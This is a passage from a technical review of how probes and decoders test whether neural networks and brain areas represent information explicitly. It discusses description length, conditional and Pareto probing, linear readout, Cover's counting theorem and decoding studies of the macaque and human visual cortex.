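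Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with one of Hewitt and Liang's least selective probes, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| State | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Online code, real labels | Online code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
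| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but the random labels took almost twice as many bits to encode. The variational code, which removes unneeded units, kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real labels and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Description length was also steadier than accuracy. On the word embeddings, it was shorter for the real labels at all ten probe sizes, while accuracy was higher for the random labels at eight of them. Changing the random seed swapped the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two higher layers, but not their ranking by description length.

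The experimenter still has to choose the type of probe, and either a prior over its weights or a training procedure and block schedule. Results that hold across ten sizes of one kind of network might not hold for another kind. Researchers now combine the method with control tasks. For example, *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, requires a probe to shorten the code for the real property without shortening it for the control task.

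### Conditional probing

Experimenters often subtract a probe's score on a baseline, such as word embeddings, from its score on a layer, but the difference can be misleading. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love" and discards it for words that have only one possible part of speech. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe would do worse on this layer than on the word embeddings, and the subtraction would hide the information the layer adds about ambiguous words.

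Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the probe the baseline in both cases. They train one probe on the baseline B together with the state h, and another on B with zeros in place of the state:

conditional gain = score(B, h) − score(B, 0)

Conditional probing measures only what a state adds to the word embeddings. With linear probes and plain subtraction, ELMo's first layer beat the word embeddings by 0.20 bits on fine-grained parts of speech, and its second layer beat them by 0.16. The conditional gains were 0.21 and 0.20, so most of the first layer's lead over the second came from information already in the word embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers under subtraction, but the part that the word embeddings lacked lasted much deeper into the network.

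ELMo's two layers have now had four assessments for the same kind of property, the last on a different collection of sentences:

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | first |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | second |
| Online description length, two hidden layers | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | first |
| Conditional gain, linear probe | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits | first, barely |

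Which layer represents parts of speech better depends on what "better" means. It could mean that a given probe is more accurate on that layer, that the probe's accuracy is harder to explain by memorised words, that parts of speech are easier to learn from the layer, or that the layer contains more of the information that context adds.

Conditional probing leaves both the probe family and the baseline to the experimenter, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct family. The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of family. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen test questions during training, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a ceiling to the baseline and measures how much of the gap between the two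 a state recovers. A falling score may then reflect a smaller gap rather than a worse state.

### The accuracy–complexity frontier

Another option is to report many probes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train probes of many sizes and plot the accuracy of each against its complexity. They keep the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under the curve, the *hypervolume*, summarizes the accuracy a representation allows across all levels of complexity.

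"Pareto Probing" argues that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough alone to choose a probe. Maximising accuracy leads back to mutual information, which is the same for every lossless state. Maximising simplicity favours one-hot vectors, which give each word in the vocabulary its own position. When complexity was measured by the overall size of a linear probe's weights, one-hot and fastText vectors gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

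*Pareto Probing* calls it nonsensical to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT. The result is less strange if the question is about format. A one-hot vector makes a word's identity as easy to read as possible, and for most words the identity determines the part of speech. A lookup table built from the training labels alone tags 86% of English words correctly. The problem is mainly the task, which rarely requires the context that BERT supplies.

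On a harder task, reconstructing the full tree of grammatical dependencies in a sentence, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but lower in Marathi (0.25 compared with 0.27).

The experimenter has to choose a measure of probe complexity, and *Pareto Probing* acknowledges that the choice affects the findings. It tries the rank of the weight table, the size of the weights, and the probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels. Weight size is a questionable measure of format. If every number in a state doubles, a probe can halve its weights and give the same answers, so a simpler probe appears to be enough even though the state's layout has not changed.

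### Matching the probe to the model

The probes discussed so far have no particular connection to the network under study. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the state. This is close to what Baker and colleagues require of a decoder that tests for usable format.

They applied the principle to attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention mechanism. For each word, a head computes a weight for every word in the sentence. It scores each pair of words by multiplying their states by two tables, K and Q, and combining the results:

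score(i, j) = (K hᵢ) · (Q hⱼ)

A softmax turns the scores into weights. The probe uses the same formula with new tables, trained so that the weights identify the grammatical links between words. It calculates a tree's probability by multiplying the weights along its links and dividing by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

English sentences carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe extracted 28.0 of those bits (90%) from BERT's best layer and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. An untrained network with BERT's architecture yielded far less. When the experimenters forced K and Q to be equal, as in a popular family of earlier probes, they recovered only 23 bits from the best layer, so the simpler probe underestimated what a real attention head could read.

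These figures describe what a head of this design could extract with suitable weights. No single head in BERT, with its actual weights, produced a close match to the trees, though several heads might do so together. It is therefore still unclear whether BERT uses the information.

The principle is arguably the least arbitrary way to choose a probe, because it bases the probe on a component of the system itself. But the experimenter still picks the component. If it is a single attention head, the probe is fairly weak. If it is everything above the layer, the probe can be a deep network, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues note that a sufficiently expressive component should be able to extract all the relevant information.

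### A ladder of decoders

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much input recovery improves with larger decoders. They used image classifiers, whose convolutional layers process one small patch at a time. Each decoder reconstructed patches from a layer's output and was scored by the share of the patches' variance it recovered. The smallest decoder was linear. The others started from the linear solution and added a hidden layer with 1, 4 or 16 times as many units as the layer had output channels.

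The test of decoder size covered 20 layers from five networks, each with trained weights, random weights and weights optimised for reconstruction. Increasing the decoder's width multiplier from 4 to 16 changed the score by less than 0.01 in 63% of these 60 cases. Spiridonov and colleagues had set a threshold of 80% beforehand, so the decoders failed the test. The score changed this little in all 21 cases where the layer had enough channels for its input, but in only 44% of the 39 where it had too few. For a layer that compresses its input, the score of any one decoder is therefore only a lower bound on what can be recovered.

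Comparisons between trained and random weights depended less on the decoder. The linear decoder and the widest one agreed in 18 of 20 layers on which weights preserved more of the input, and switching between these decoders changed the difference between trained and random weights by a median of 0.010. In the other two layers, the choice of decoder reversed the answer. The study decoded the whole input to a layer rather than a particular property, so its results bear more on how much of the input remains readable than on what is explicit.

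### When a larger probe changes nothing

Sometimes a more powerful probe doesn't change the verdict. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examined small models trained on formal sequence tasks. In some of them a linear probe scored only 0.560, and a probe with a hidden layer did slightly worse, at 0.525. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that linear probes of the vision model DINOv3 made larger errors on intense conditions than on moderate ones, and neither a two-layer probe nor a small transformer removed the gap. When several kinds of probe fail, that is better evidence that information is missing than the failure of any single probe, although a more powerful probe might still recover it.

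At the other extreme, some researchers use a language model as the decoder and have it describe another model's states in words. The decoder has extensive knowledge of its own, so its descriptions may not come from those states at all. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates whether these descriptions reflect the target model's knowledge.

An experimenter can also avoid training a classifier by subtracting the average state for examples without a property from the average for examples with it, and using the resulting direction on new material. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that the experimenter then no longer chooses the probe's size. It still compares such directions with two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions.

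Intervention experiments have the same problem. In *causal abstraction*, researchers look for a map between a network's states and the variables of a simple algorithm. They then change the part of the state that corresponds to a variable and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In experiments, such maps worked almost perfectly even on networks with random weights, and they carried over to new test data. The paper recommends using linear maps where there is reason to think the network encodes the features linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

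## The argument for linear readout as the dividing line

Many neuroscientists define information as explicit when a linear decoder can read it. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, write that if a linear combination of the neurons' activities gives a property, "the property is explicitly represented". Misaki and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, add a reason. Linearly decodable information allows "biologically plausible readout in a single step", meaning a single unit could extract it from the pattern of activity it receives.

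That reason suggests an argument:

1. Information in a state is explicit if and only if the next stage of the system can extract it in one step.
2. In one step, the next stage can take a weighted sum of its inputs and compare the result with a threshold, but can do nothing more.
3. So information is explicit if and only if a weighted sum can extract it.

Step 1 is a version of Kirsh's process view, with "one step" as the limit on how much computation a reader may do. Step 2 is a factual claim about how brains or networks work, so it could be true of one system and false of another. Without the words "nothing more", the argument would show that linearly decodable information is explicit, but not that other information is implicit.

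### Why not a stronger decoder?

Researchers also prefer linear decoders because they distrust nonlinear ones. Ritchie and colleagues credit Kamitani and Tong with first warning that a nonlinear method may reflect the tuning of the analysis algorithm rather than that of the neurons. Naselaris and colleagues warned that a powerful enough nonlinear classifier could "decode almost any arbitrary feature" from information that a brain region contains only implicitly.

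This worry rules out unlimited decoders, but it doesn't show that decoders should be linear. A probe with two hidden units is nonlinear, and there are still many features it can't decode.

A better reason comes from algebra. Suppose a stage of processing only takes weighted sums, so that it turns a state h into Ah, where A is a table of weights. A linear probe with weights w then computes

w · (Ah) = (Aᵀw) · h

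where Aᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the original state, so a linear probe could already have extracted the same thing before this stage. If a property is more linearly decodable after a stage than before it, the stage must have done something nonlinear. Experimenters can therefore credit that work to the system and not to the probe.

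Any number of linear steps in a row is equivalent to a single linear step, whereas two small nonlinear probes with one hidden layer each, placed one after the other, can compute things that neither could compute alone. This makes linear readout a natural dividing line, although it also makes "one step" a slightly misleading description. Information is linearly decodable if a reader can extract it without any nonlinear step before the final threshold.

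Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) write in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a linear decoder may miss information in a more complex format, but experimenters learn more about the format when it succeeds than when a flexible decoder does. They add that the test data must suit the claim. A linear decoder could use retinal activity to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, even on new measurements of the responses to those two photographs. To show that a brain area separates cats from dogs, experimenters have to train the decoder on some cats and dogs and test it on others.

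### Untangling in the visual system

The main evidence from brains concerns the ventral stream, a series of areas from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Each object traces out a crumpled surface in the retina's activity, and DiCarlo and Cox propose that the ventral stream gradually untangles these surfaces. Each area makes them flatter and easier to separate, until a flat boundary can divide one object from the rest.

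*Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* compares the surfaces to tangled shoelaces, which a person can separate without cutting. Untangling can likewise separate two objects while preserving where each state lies on its own surface, and therefore information about the object's position and angle.

DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe recognition as a cascade of largely feedforward computations, but note that the algorithm is still poorly understood. Their proposal can still be tested, because it implies that linear decoders should recognise objects better from IT than from earlier areas, especially when the objects vary in position, size and angle.

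Majaj, Hong and colleagues tested this in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates* (2015), using 5,760 images of 64 computer-modelled objects, eight in each of eight categories such as animals, cars and faces. Each image showed one object against a random natural background, and most images also varied the object's position, size and angle. The researchers used these images to build 64 recognition tests, such as telling cars from other objects or one face from seven others.

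They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. For each image, they averaged each site's firing rate over a tenth of a second and across many presentations, typically about 50. They then trained linear decoders on some images and tested them on others. 104 people also took the same recognition tests after seeing each image for a tenth of a second.

The comparison used accuracy and the correlation between the decoder's scores and the human scores across all 64 tests. The correlation shows whether the same tests are hard for both the decoder and people. The typical correlation between one person's scores and the pooled human scores was 0.93. Decoders with about 100 or more IT sites were statistically indistinguishable from a person by this measure. All the decoders based on V4, simulated V1 neurons or raw pixels failed.

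A lack of information does not fully explain why V4 failed. In an additional set of 32 tests with objects at the centre of gaze, decoders using 58 V4 sites beat the human participants on 12 tests, mostly those with fixed views. Yet the correlation with human scores was −0.20 for V4, compared with 0.87 for IT. In the main experiment, V4 decoders also did better than people on some tests with fixed views and worse on tests with large changes of view. This pattern would be expected if V4 contains detailed information about objects that is not yet untangled.

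Majaj and colleagues also estimated that a linear decoder would need about 529 sites in IT or 22,096 in V4, roughly 42 times as many, to match average human accuracy. Even then, the V4 decoder would not reproduce the human pattern of easy and hard tests.

These results are better evidence for linear readout than successful decoding alone, because a weighted sum of IT activity predicted how well people do on each test. But the neurons were from monkeys and the behaviour was from people, so the comparison assumes that the two species find the same tests hard. The training and test images showed the same 64 objects, so the decoders had to generalise to new views and backgrounds but not to new objects. Linear readout was sufficient to account for the human scores, but the study tested no decoder more complex than a weighted sum, so it doesn't rule out that the brain uses one.

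In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) asked whether the same trend holds for properties that don't depend on an object's category. They trained linear decoders to read properties such as position, size and angle from recorded V4 and IT responses and simulated V1 responses to the same kind of images. All of them became more linearly decodable along the ventral stream, and the IT decoders matched human performance.

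The result for position is surprising because vision scientists often think of position as a simple property that early areas handle. V1 does carry precise information about where edges are, but in a cluttered photograph a readout must also separate the object's edges from all the others. This may be why the object's position is easier to read out from later areas. The result is also evidence against the idea that making category explicit requires discarding all other information.

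Evidence from human brain scans is consistent with this. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* (2022) reports that information about object location peaked in the lateral occipital complex, a high-level visual region. Artificial networks trained only to categorise objects showed a similar pattern. Other properties may be readable throughout the pathway. According to *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026), experimenters can decode orientation from macaque brain scans at stages from V1 to IT, perhaps because different stages need the same information in different formats.

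### Linear probes of artificial networks

Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes in 2016, chose them because the last layer of an image classifier is itself linear. Training therefore pushes the state just before that layer into a form that a weighted sum can use. The training objective doesn't require this of earlier layers, but the probes still improved almost steadily with depth, both in ResNet-50 and in a small network that recognised handwritten digits.

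Even before training, when the digit network's weights were still random, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% through the network, with the largest drop at the first rectifier. A nonlinear step can therefore make a property more linearly decodable by chance. An increase in linear decodability shows that the network has reformatted the information, but not that it learned to do so.

Research on language models now often starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of states. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022. In early word embeddings, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so a single direction seemed to encode gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new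 papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, is false. If it were true, a linear probe would be a good test for any of them. Lee and colleagues cite several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, since researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective, among others. But the weak version can't justify treating everything else as implicit. Lee and colleagues point out that it is also very hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

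In certain language models, a linear map can take the state for a country to the state for its capital, but no comparable map works from companies to their chief executives, even though the models have learned both relations well. A model can evidently use knowledge that a linear map doesn't capture. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found that linear maps tend to appear for relations whose members often occur together in the training text.

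Proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the last layer, where the model computes scores for the next token as weighted sums of its state, but most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. One study of properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy found that linear probing and intervention worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem. It is also a difficulty for the one-step argument, because the layer with a purely linear reader is not the layer where linear decoding usually works best.

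Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with separate claims about one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and constants b satisfy

average loss of (Wh + b) ≤ ε

where the loss measures how far the prediction is from the feature's true value, and ε is the error that the researcher will tolerate. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which researchers have to test by intervening on the state. This definition makes claims about linear representation testable, but it still leaves the experimenter to choose a tolerance.

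### What a neuron can read in one step

The argument also depends on the next stage computing only a weighted sum and a threshold. Baker and colleagues observe that this assumption may underestimate what a single neuron can do and overestimate how many neurons it can receive input from.

A neuron with a different response curve could extract more than a linear probe can. Suppose it adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and responds only when the total is close to 1. It stays silent for totals of 0 and 2, so it computes the exclusive-or that no linear probe could read out.

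Kriegeskorte and Douglas also include *radial basis functions* among the operations that single neurons can implement. Such a unit responds most strongly to one preferred pattern, and less strongly the further its input is from that pattern. If a state is a single number that can be −1, 0 or 1, the unit can pick out the middle value, which no threshold on a weighted sum can do. But it cannot compute the exclusive-or. For any preferred pattern, the squared distances to (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as those to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that pattern can't be closer to both members of one pair than to both members of the other. Which properties count as explicit therefore depends on which kind of nonlinear neuron reads the state.

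Sparse wiring has the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 neurons each carry a weak signal about a yes-or-no property, with independent noise, and the best linear decoder of all 1,000 is right 93% of the time. If the signals are equally strong, a downstream neuron connected to 50 of them could be right only 63% of the time. Now suppose one neuron carries the entire signal and the other 999 carry only noise. A linear decoder of the whole population would still be right 93% of the time, but a downstream neuron could match it with a single connection. Both codes get the same score on the usual linear test, although the second is much easier for a real neuron to read.

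The same problem affects the estimate for IT. Majaj and colleagues calculated that matching human accuracy on single presentations would require a weighted sum over about 60,000 individual neurons. A typical cortical neuron receives thousands of connections, so one neuron probably couldn't compute that sum. Several neurons could each sum the responses of part of the population and pass their totals to another neuron, but this would give the same result only if these intermediate neurons responded roughly in proportion to their inputs. A neuron might also need fewer connections if they came from especially informative cells, since the estimate assumes randomly chosen ones.

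### Can brains make do with linear readout?

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, give a theoretical reason to think linear readout could be enough. They model a brain circuit as a large network whose activity encodes a small number K of underlying variables, and assume that weighted sums of the activity give those variables. They prove that, in a broad class of such networks, a linear readout can approximate any smooth function of the variables, though the network may need K + 1 variables instead of K. The network performs the nonlinear computation itself, so a linear readout can recover the result, much as adding the product of two bits made their exclusive-or linearly decodable.

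They also compared decoders on recordings from up to eight regions of the mouse cortex, with an average of about 3,600 neurons. The mice saw one of two stimuli and, after a short delay, either licked a spout or held back. Linear and nonlinear decoders identified the trial type almost equally well. When the experimenters first compressed the activity to three dimensions, the linear decoders did slightly better, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted.

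This result is encouraging for linear readout, but the task was easy. The analysis used only trials in which the mouse responded correctly, so the stimulus and the response always matched, and a decoder could use signals related to either. The theorem shows that a network can arrange its activity for linear readout, but not that brains generally do.

### A unit, a layer or a block

In a transformer, researchers know exactly which components read a state. The model is a stack of *blocks*, each containing attention heads and a small feed-forward network. The model *normalises* a state before either part reads it. Many models do this by dividing every number in the state by r, a measure of the numbers' overall size, then multiplying each result by a learned weight. The attention heads and the feed-forward network each start by taking weighted sums of the normalised state.

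Normalisation itself is nonlinear, because r depends on the state. It makes little difference to a yes-or-no linear probe, however. Leaving aside the learned rescaling, which a probe can absorb into its weights,

w · (h / r) = (w · h) / r

Since r is positive, both sides have the same sign as w · h, so a probe without an added constant gives the same answer before and after normalisation. To this extent the linear criterion suits transformers well, because a linear probe closely resembles the first operation every component performs.

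But each component does more than a linear readout. An attention head multiplies weighted sums of one state by weighted sums of another. If each state contains a bit, coded as −1 or 1, one such product is 1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ, so it encodes their exclusive-or. The feed-forward network has a hidden layer, so it can compute the exclusive-or of two bits in the same state, using the same two subtractions as the two-pixel layer.

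Whether the exclusive-or is explicit in the raw bits thus depends on what counts as one step:

| What counts as one step | Can it extract the exclusive-or? |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum and a threshold | No |
| One rectifier unit | No |
| One radial basis unit | No |
| One unit that responds only to intermediate totals | Yes |
| A layer of rectifiers followed by a weighted sum | Yes |
| A whole transformer block | Yes |

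A layer of rectifiers on its own is harder to classify. Each of the two units in the two-pixel layer detects one kind of edge. Neither computes the exclusive-or alone, but the next weighted sum can compute it from their two outputs. Whether the layer has extracted the exclusive-or or only prepared it for extraction depends on where the step ends.

Choosing the block as the step also makes properties count as explicit earlier in the network. Suppose a property becomes linearly decodable only after the tenth block. A reader that may apply a whole block and then a weighted sum can extract it from the tenth block's input, so the property is already explicit there. If the reader may apply two blocks, the property is explicit in the ninth block's input, and so on back to the prompt. If the reader may apply the entire network, everything in the network's output is explicit in the prompt, which brings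 back the problem with recoverability.

This is a good reason to prefer a small step, and a weighted sum is the smallest one that transformer components share. But it only justifies a convention. It isn't evidence that the model has only linear access to its own states. Researchers who want to know what the next block can use have to study that block, including its nonlinear parts and actual weights.

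### Linearity as an approximation

A defender of the linear criterion can accept these objections and still treat the criterion as a useful idealisation. On this view, explicitness is a matter of degree, as it was for Kirsh, and depends on how much computation a reader must do. Weighted sums require little computation from almost any reader made of neurons or network units. They are also practical for experimenters because, as Baker and colleagues note, fitting more complex decoders can take prohibitive amounts of data. A shared standard also makes layers or brain areas easier to compare.

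This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up the claim that linear decodability defines explicitness. If what matters is the amount of work, nothing changes sharply at the boundary between linear and nonlinear readout. A readout network needs only two hidden units to extract the exclusive-or of two bits, whereas finding the prime factors of a very large number may take an enormous amount of computation. Both fail the linear test, so failing it doesn't by itself show that information is hard to extract.

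Properties that pass the linear test also differ in how easy they are to read out. A weighted sum of a few strong signals is easier to compute than one that depends on thousands of weak signals and precisely set weights. The gap between the estimates for IT and V4 shows how large this difference can be, even when both decoders are linear. Someone who defends linearity as an approximation should therefore report whether a linear decoder succeeds and how many units it needs, and should try a small nonlinear decoder before calling any information implicit.

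## Why success with a linear probe may not show explicitness

Linear probes are weak compared with other decoders, but even a weak probe is flexible when the state is long. In GPT-2 Small, for example, each state has 768 numbers, so training a linear probe adjusts 768 weights and a constant. With only a few hundred examples, the probe can usually separate any two groups of states, including groups the experimenter picked by tossing a coin.

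### How many labellings a flat boundary can separate

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out when this flexibility runs out. A labelling gives each of p points a "yes" or a "no", so there are 2^p possible labellings. Suppose the points are in *general position*, meaning that they have no special alignment, such as three points of a plane on one line. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate then depends only on p and on N, the number of values the probe can adjust:

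C(p, N) = 2 × [B(p − 1, 0) + B(p − 1, 1) + … + B(p − 1, N − 1)]

Here B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula applies to boundaries through the origin. It also covers a probe with an added constant if we treat the constant as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so a state of 768 numbers gives N = 769. Cover and Efron trace the geometry behind the count to the mathematician Jakob Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826.

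Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time:

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, because the new point lies on one side of the boundary or the other. It extends in both ways if a boundary that separates the old points can also pass through the new one, since a tiny shift then puts the new point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point leaves one fewer adjustable value, so C(p, N − 1) labellings extend in both ways.

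In the two-pixel example, N = 3, counting the two pixels and a constant. A straight line can separate all 8 labellings of the pictures (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For 6 of those 8, the line can also pass through (1, 1), so shifting it slightly can give that picture either label. This makes 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings of the four pictures, out of 16. The two that a line can't separate are "the pixels differ" and "the pixels match".

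For a state of 768 numbers, the formula gives these shares:

| Points | Labellings a linear probe can separate |
|---|---|
| Up to 769 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

The share is exactly half at 1,538 points, which is twice the number of adjustable values. Cover therefore put the capacity of such a boundary at two points per adjustable value.

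A perfect score on 700 training sentences is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the states, since the probe could have fit random labels perfectly. A perfect score on 10,000 sentences is strong evidence, because almost no arbitrary labelling of that many points is separable. The count is slightly less exact in practice, because probes usually make some errors, which lets them fit more labellings approximately, and real states may not be in general position.

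### What held-out testing leaves open

A probe that has only fitted coin-toss labels will get about half of new cases right, so testing on new cases exposes it. But those cases must not repeat items the probe could have memorized. Kriegeskorte and Douglas want cat and dog decoders tested on new animals, and they add that training on more photographs is no substitute if the test reuses those photographs. The retina has about a million output cells, which gives a linear decoder enough weights to separate thousands of particular photographs in almost any way. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks similarly relied on words that appeared in both the training and test data.

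Held-out testing also fails to separate properties that occur together in both the training and test data. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a brain-scanning study that uses pictures of small living things and large non-living things. One neuroscientist trains a classifier to separate living from non-living. Another finds the data after the labels have been lost and trains a classifier to separate small from large. The two classifiers get the same score because their labels differ only in name. Testing on pictures of cows and teacups would separate the two properties, but Gessell and colleagues argue that some unnoticed third property could still fit the data. Most experiments have this limitation, and each better-chosen test set still rules out some alternatives.

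### Linear decoding from random networks

A linear probe can also pass a strict held-out test on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose a layer keeps both pixels of the two-pixel pictures and adds one rectifier unit with arbitrary weights:

h = max(0, 0.7x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.1)

| x₁ | x₂ | h | 20h − 11x₁ + 5x₂ − 2 | Do the pixels differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | yes |
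| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | no |

A weighted sum of the three numbers now detects the edge perfectly, although nobody chose the unit's weights for that purpose. Almost any other weights would also work, as long as the unit is active for some of the pictures and inactive for others. Cover's formula explains why, since three numbers and a constant give N = 4, which means a linear probe can separate every labelling of four points in general position.

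By the linear criterion, this layer makes all 16 yes-or-no properties of the pictures explicit. Likewise, if a layer places the whole numbers from 0 to 7 in general position in seven dimensions, all 256 of their yes-or-no properties are linearly decodable. So on a small set of inputs, linear decodability can be almost as easy to achieve as recoverability. It is much harder to achieve on a large set, because a state of 768 numbers can make only a tiny share of the possible properties of a million sentences linearly decodable.

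Experimenters run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights to find out how much training contributed to the probe's success. Li and colleagues' linear probe was less than half as accurate on a random copy of GPT-2 as on the trained model, so its success depended heavily on training. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network did almost as well as ELMo, but it kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, which already contained most of what the probe needed. Their baseline therefore tested only what the higher layers had learned.

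A high probe score on a random network correctly shows that the property is linearly decodable there, and a later unit with suitable weights could read it. The baseline therefore tests whether training produced the format, not whether the format is explicit.

### The premises of the decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reject the decoder's dictum even for linear classifiers that pass held-out tests. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

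1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from patterns of brain activity, the patterns carry information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, some procedure must be able to decode it.
3. A neural representation is a state that carries information about its causes, in a format that lets later processes use it.
4. A linear classifier works enough like the brain's own readout to stand in for it.
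5. So if a linear classifier can decode information from a pattern, that is good evidence that the pattern represents the information.

Ritchie and colleagues mainly dispute premise 4, which relies on the one-step argument for linear readout. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain cannot. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. Training rewards a classifier for using any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. A downstream neuron may also compute a weighted sum, but of different inputs and with different weights.

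The classifier's weights do not reliably show what information it has used. Suppose one voxel records a signal plus noise, and a neighbouring voxel records only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the pure signal, so a good classifier gives a large weight to a voxel that carries no information about the signal on its own. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe this as a general problem with interpreting maps of decoder weights.

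### Motion in V1 and V5/MT+

The visual area V5/MT+ specialises in motion. About 85% of the neurons in the corresponding area of the monkey brain respond selectively to the direction of movement, compared with 20–30% in V1. In *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction in the Human Visual Cortex*, Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009) used functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen, while volunteers watched red or green dots rotate clockwise or anticlockwise. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+. Anyone who used decoding accuracy to judge which area represents motion would wrongly choose V1 over V5/MT+.

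*Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex* (Wang, Merriam and colleagues, 2014) gives a likely reason for this kind of result. Five volunteers watched dots drift in one of eight directions inside fixed windows. V1 contains a map of the visual field, and its response was strongest at the edge of the window where the motion began. When the dots moved right, for example, the part of V1 that responds to the left edge was most active. A classifier could therefore decode the direction from the location of the strongest activity, without using any direction-selective neurons. V5/MT+ did not show this bias.

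Wang and colleagues then surrounded the windows with randomly moving dots, which hid the edges. The bias in V1 largely disappeared and decoding accuracy fell, while accuracy in V5/MT+ stayed low. Across volunteers, areas and displays, the bias and the strength of the signal together explained 75% of the variation in accuracy. The same bias may not explain Seymour and colleagues' result, since their dots rotated instead of drifting across a window. Still, Wang and colleagues' findings show that a classifier can decode motion from an area without using the area's code for motion.

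### The disputed source of orientation decoding

Orientation is a more surprising case because electrode recordings show that V1 neurons represent it. The neurons form narrow columns, and those in each column respond most strongly to one orientation. *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* estimates that a typical voxel covers about 25 columns with a range of preferred orientations, which should largely cancel out. Yet classifiers can decode the orientation of striped patterns from V1 scans.

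Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Some voxels may happen to contain slightly more columns that prefer one orientation than another. Alternatively, V1 may have a coarser map of orientation that spans many voxels. Or the classifier may be using the edges of the display, as it seems to do for motion.

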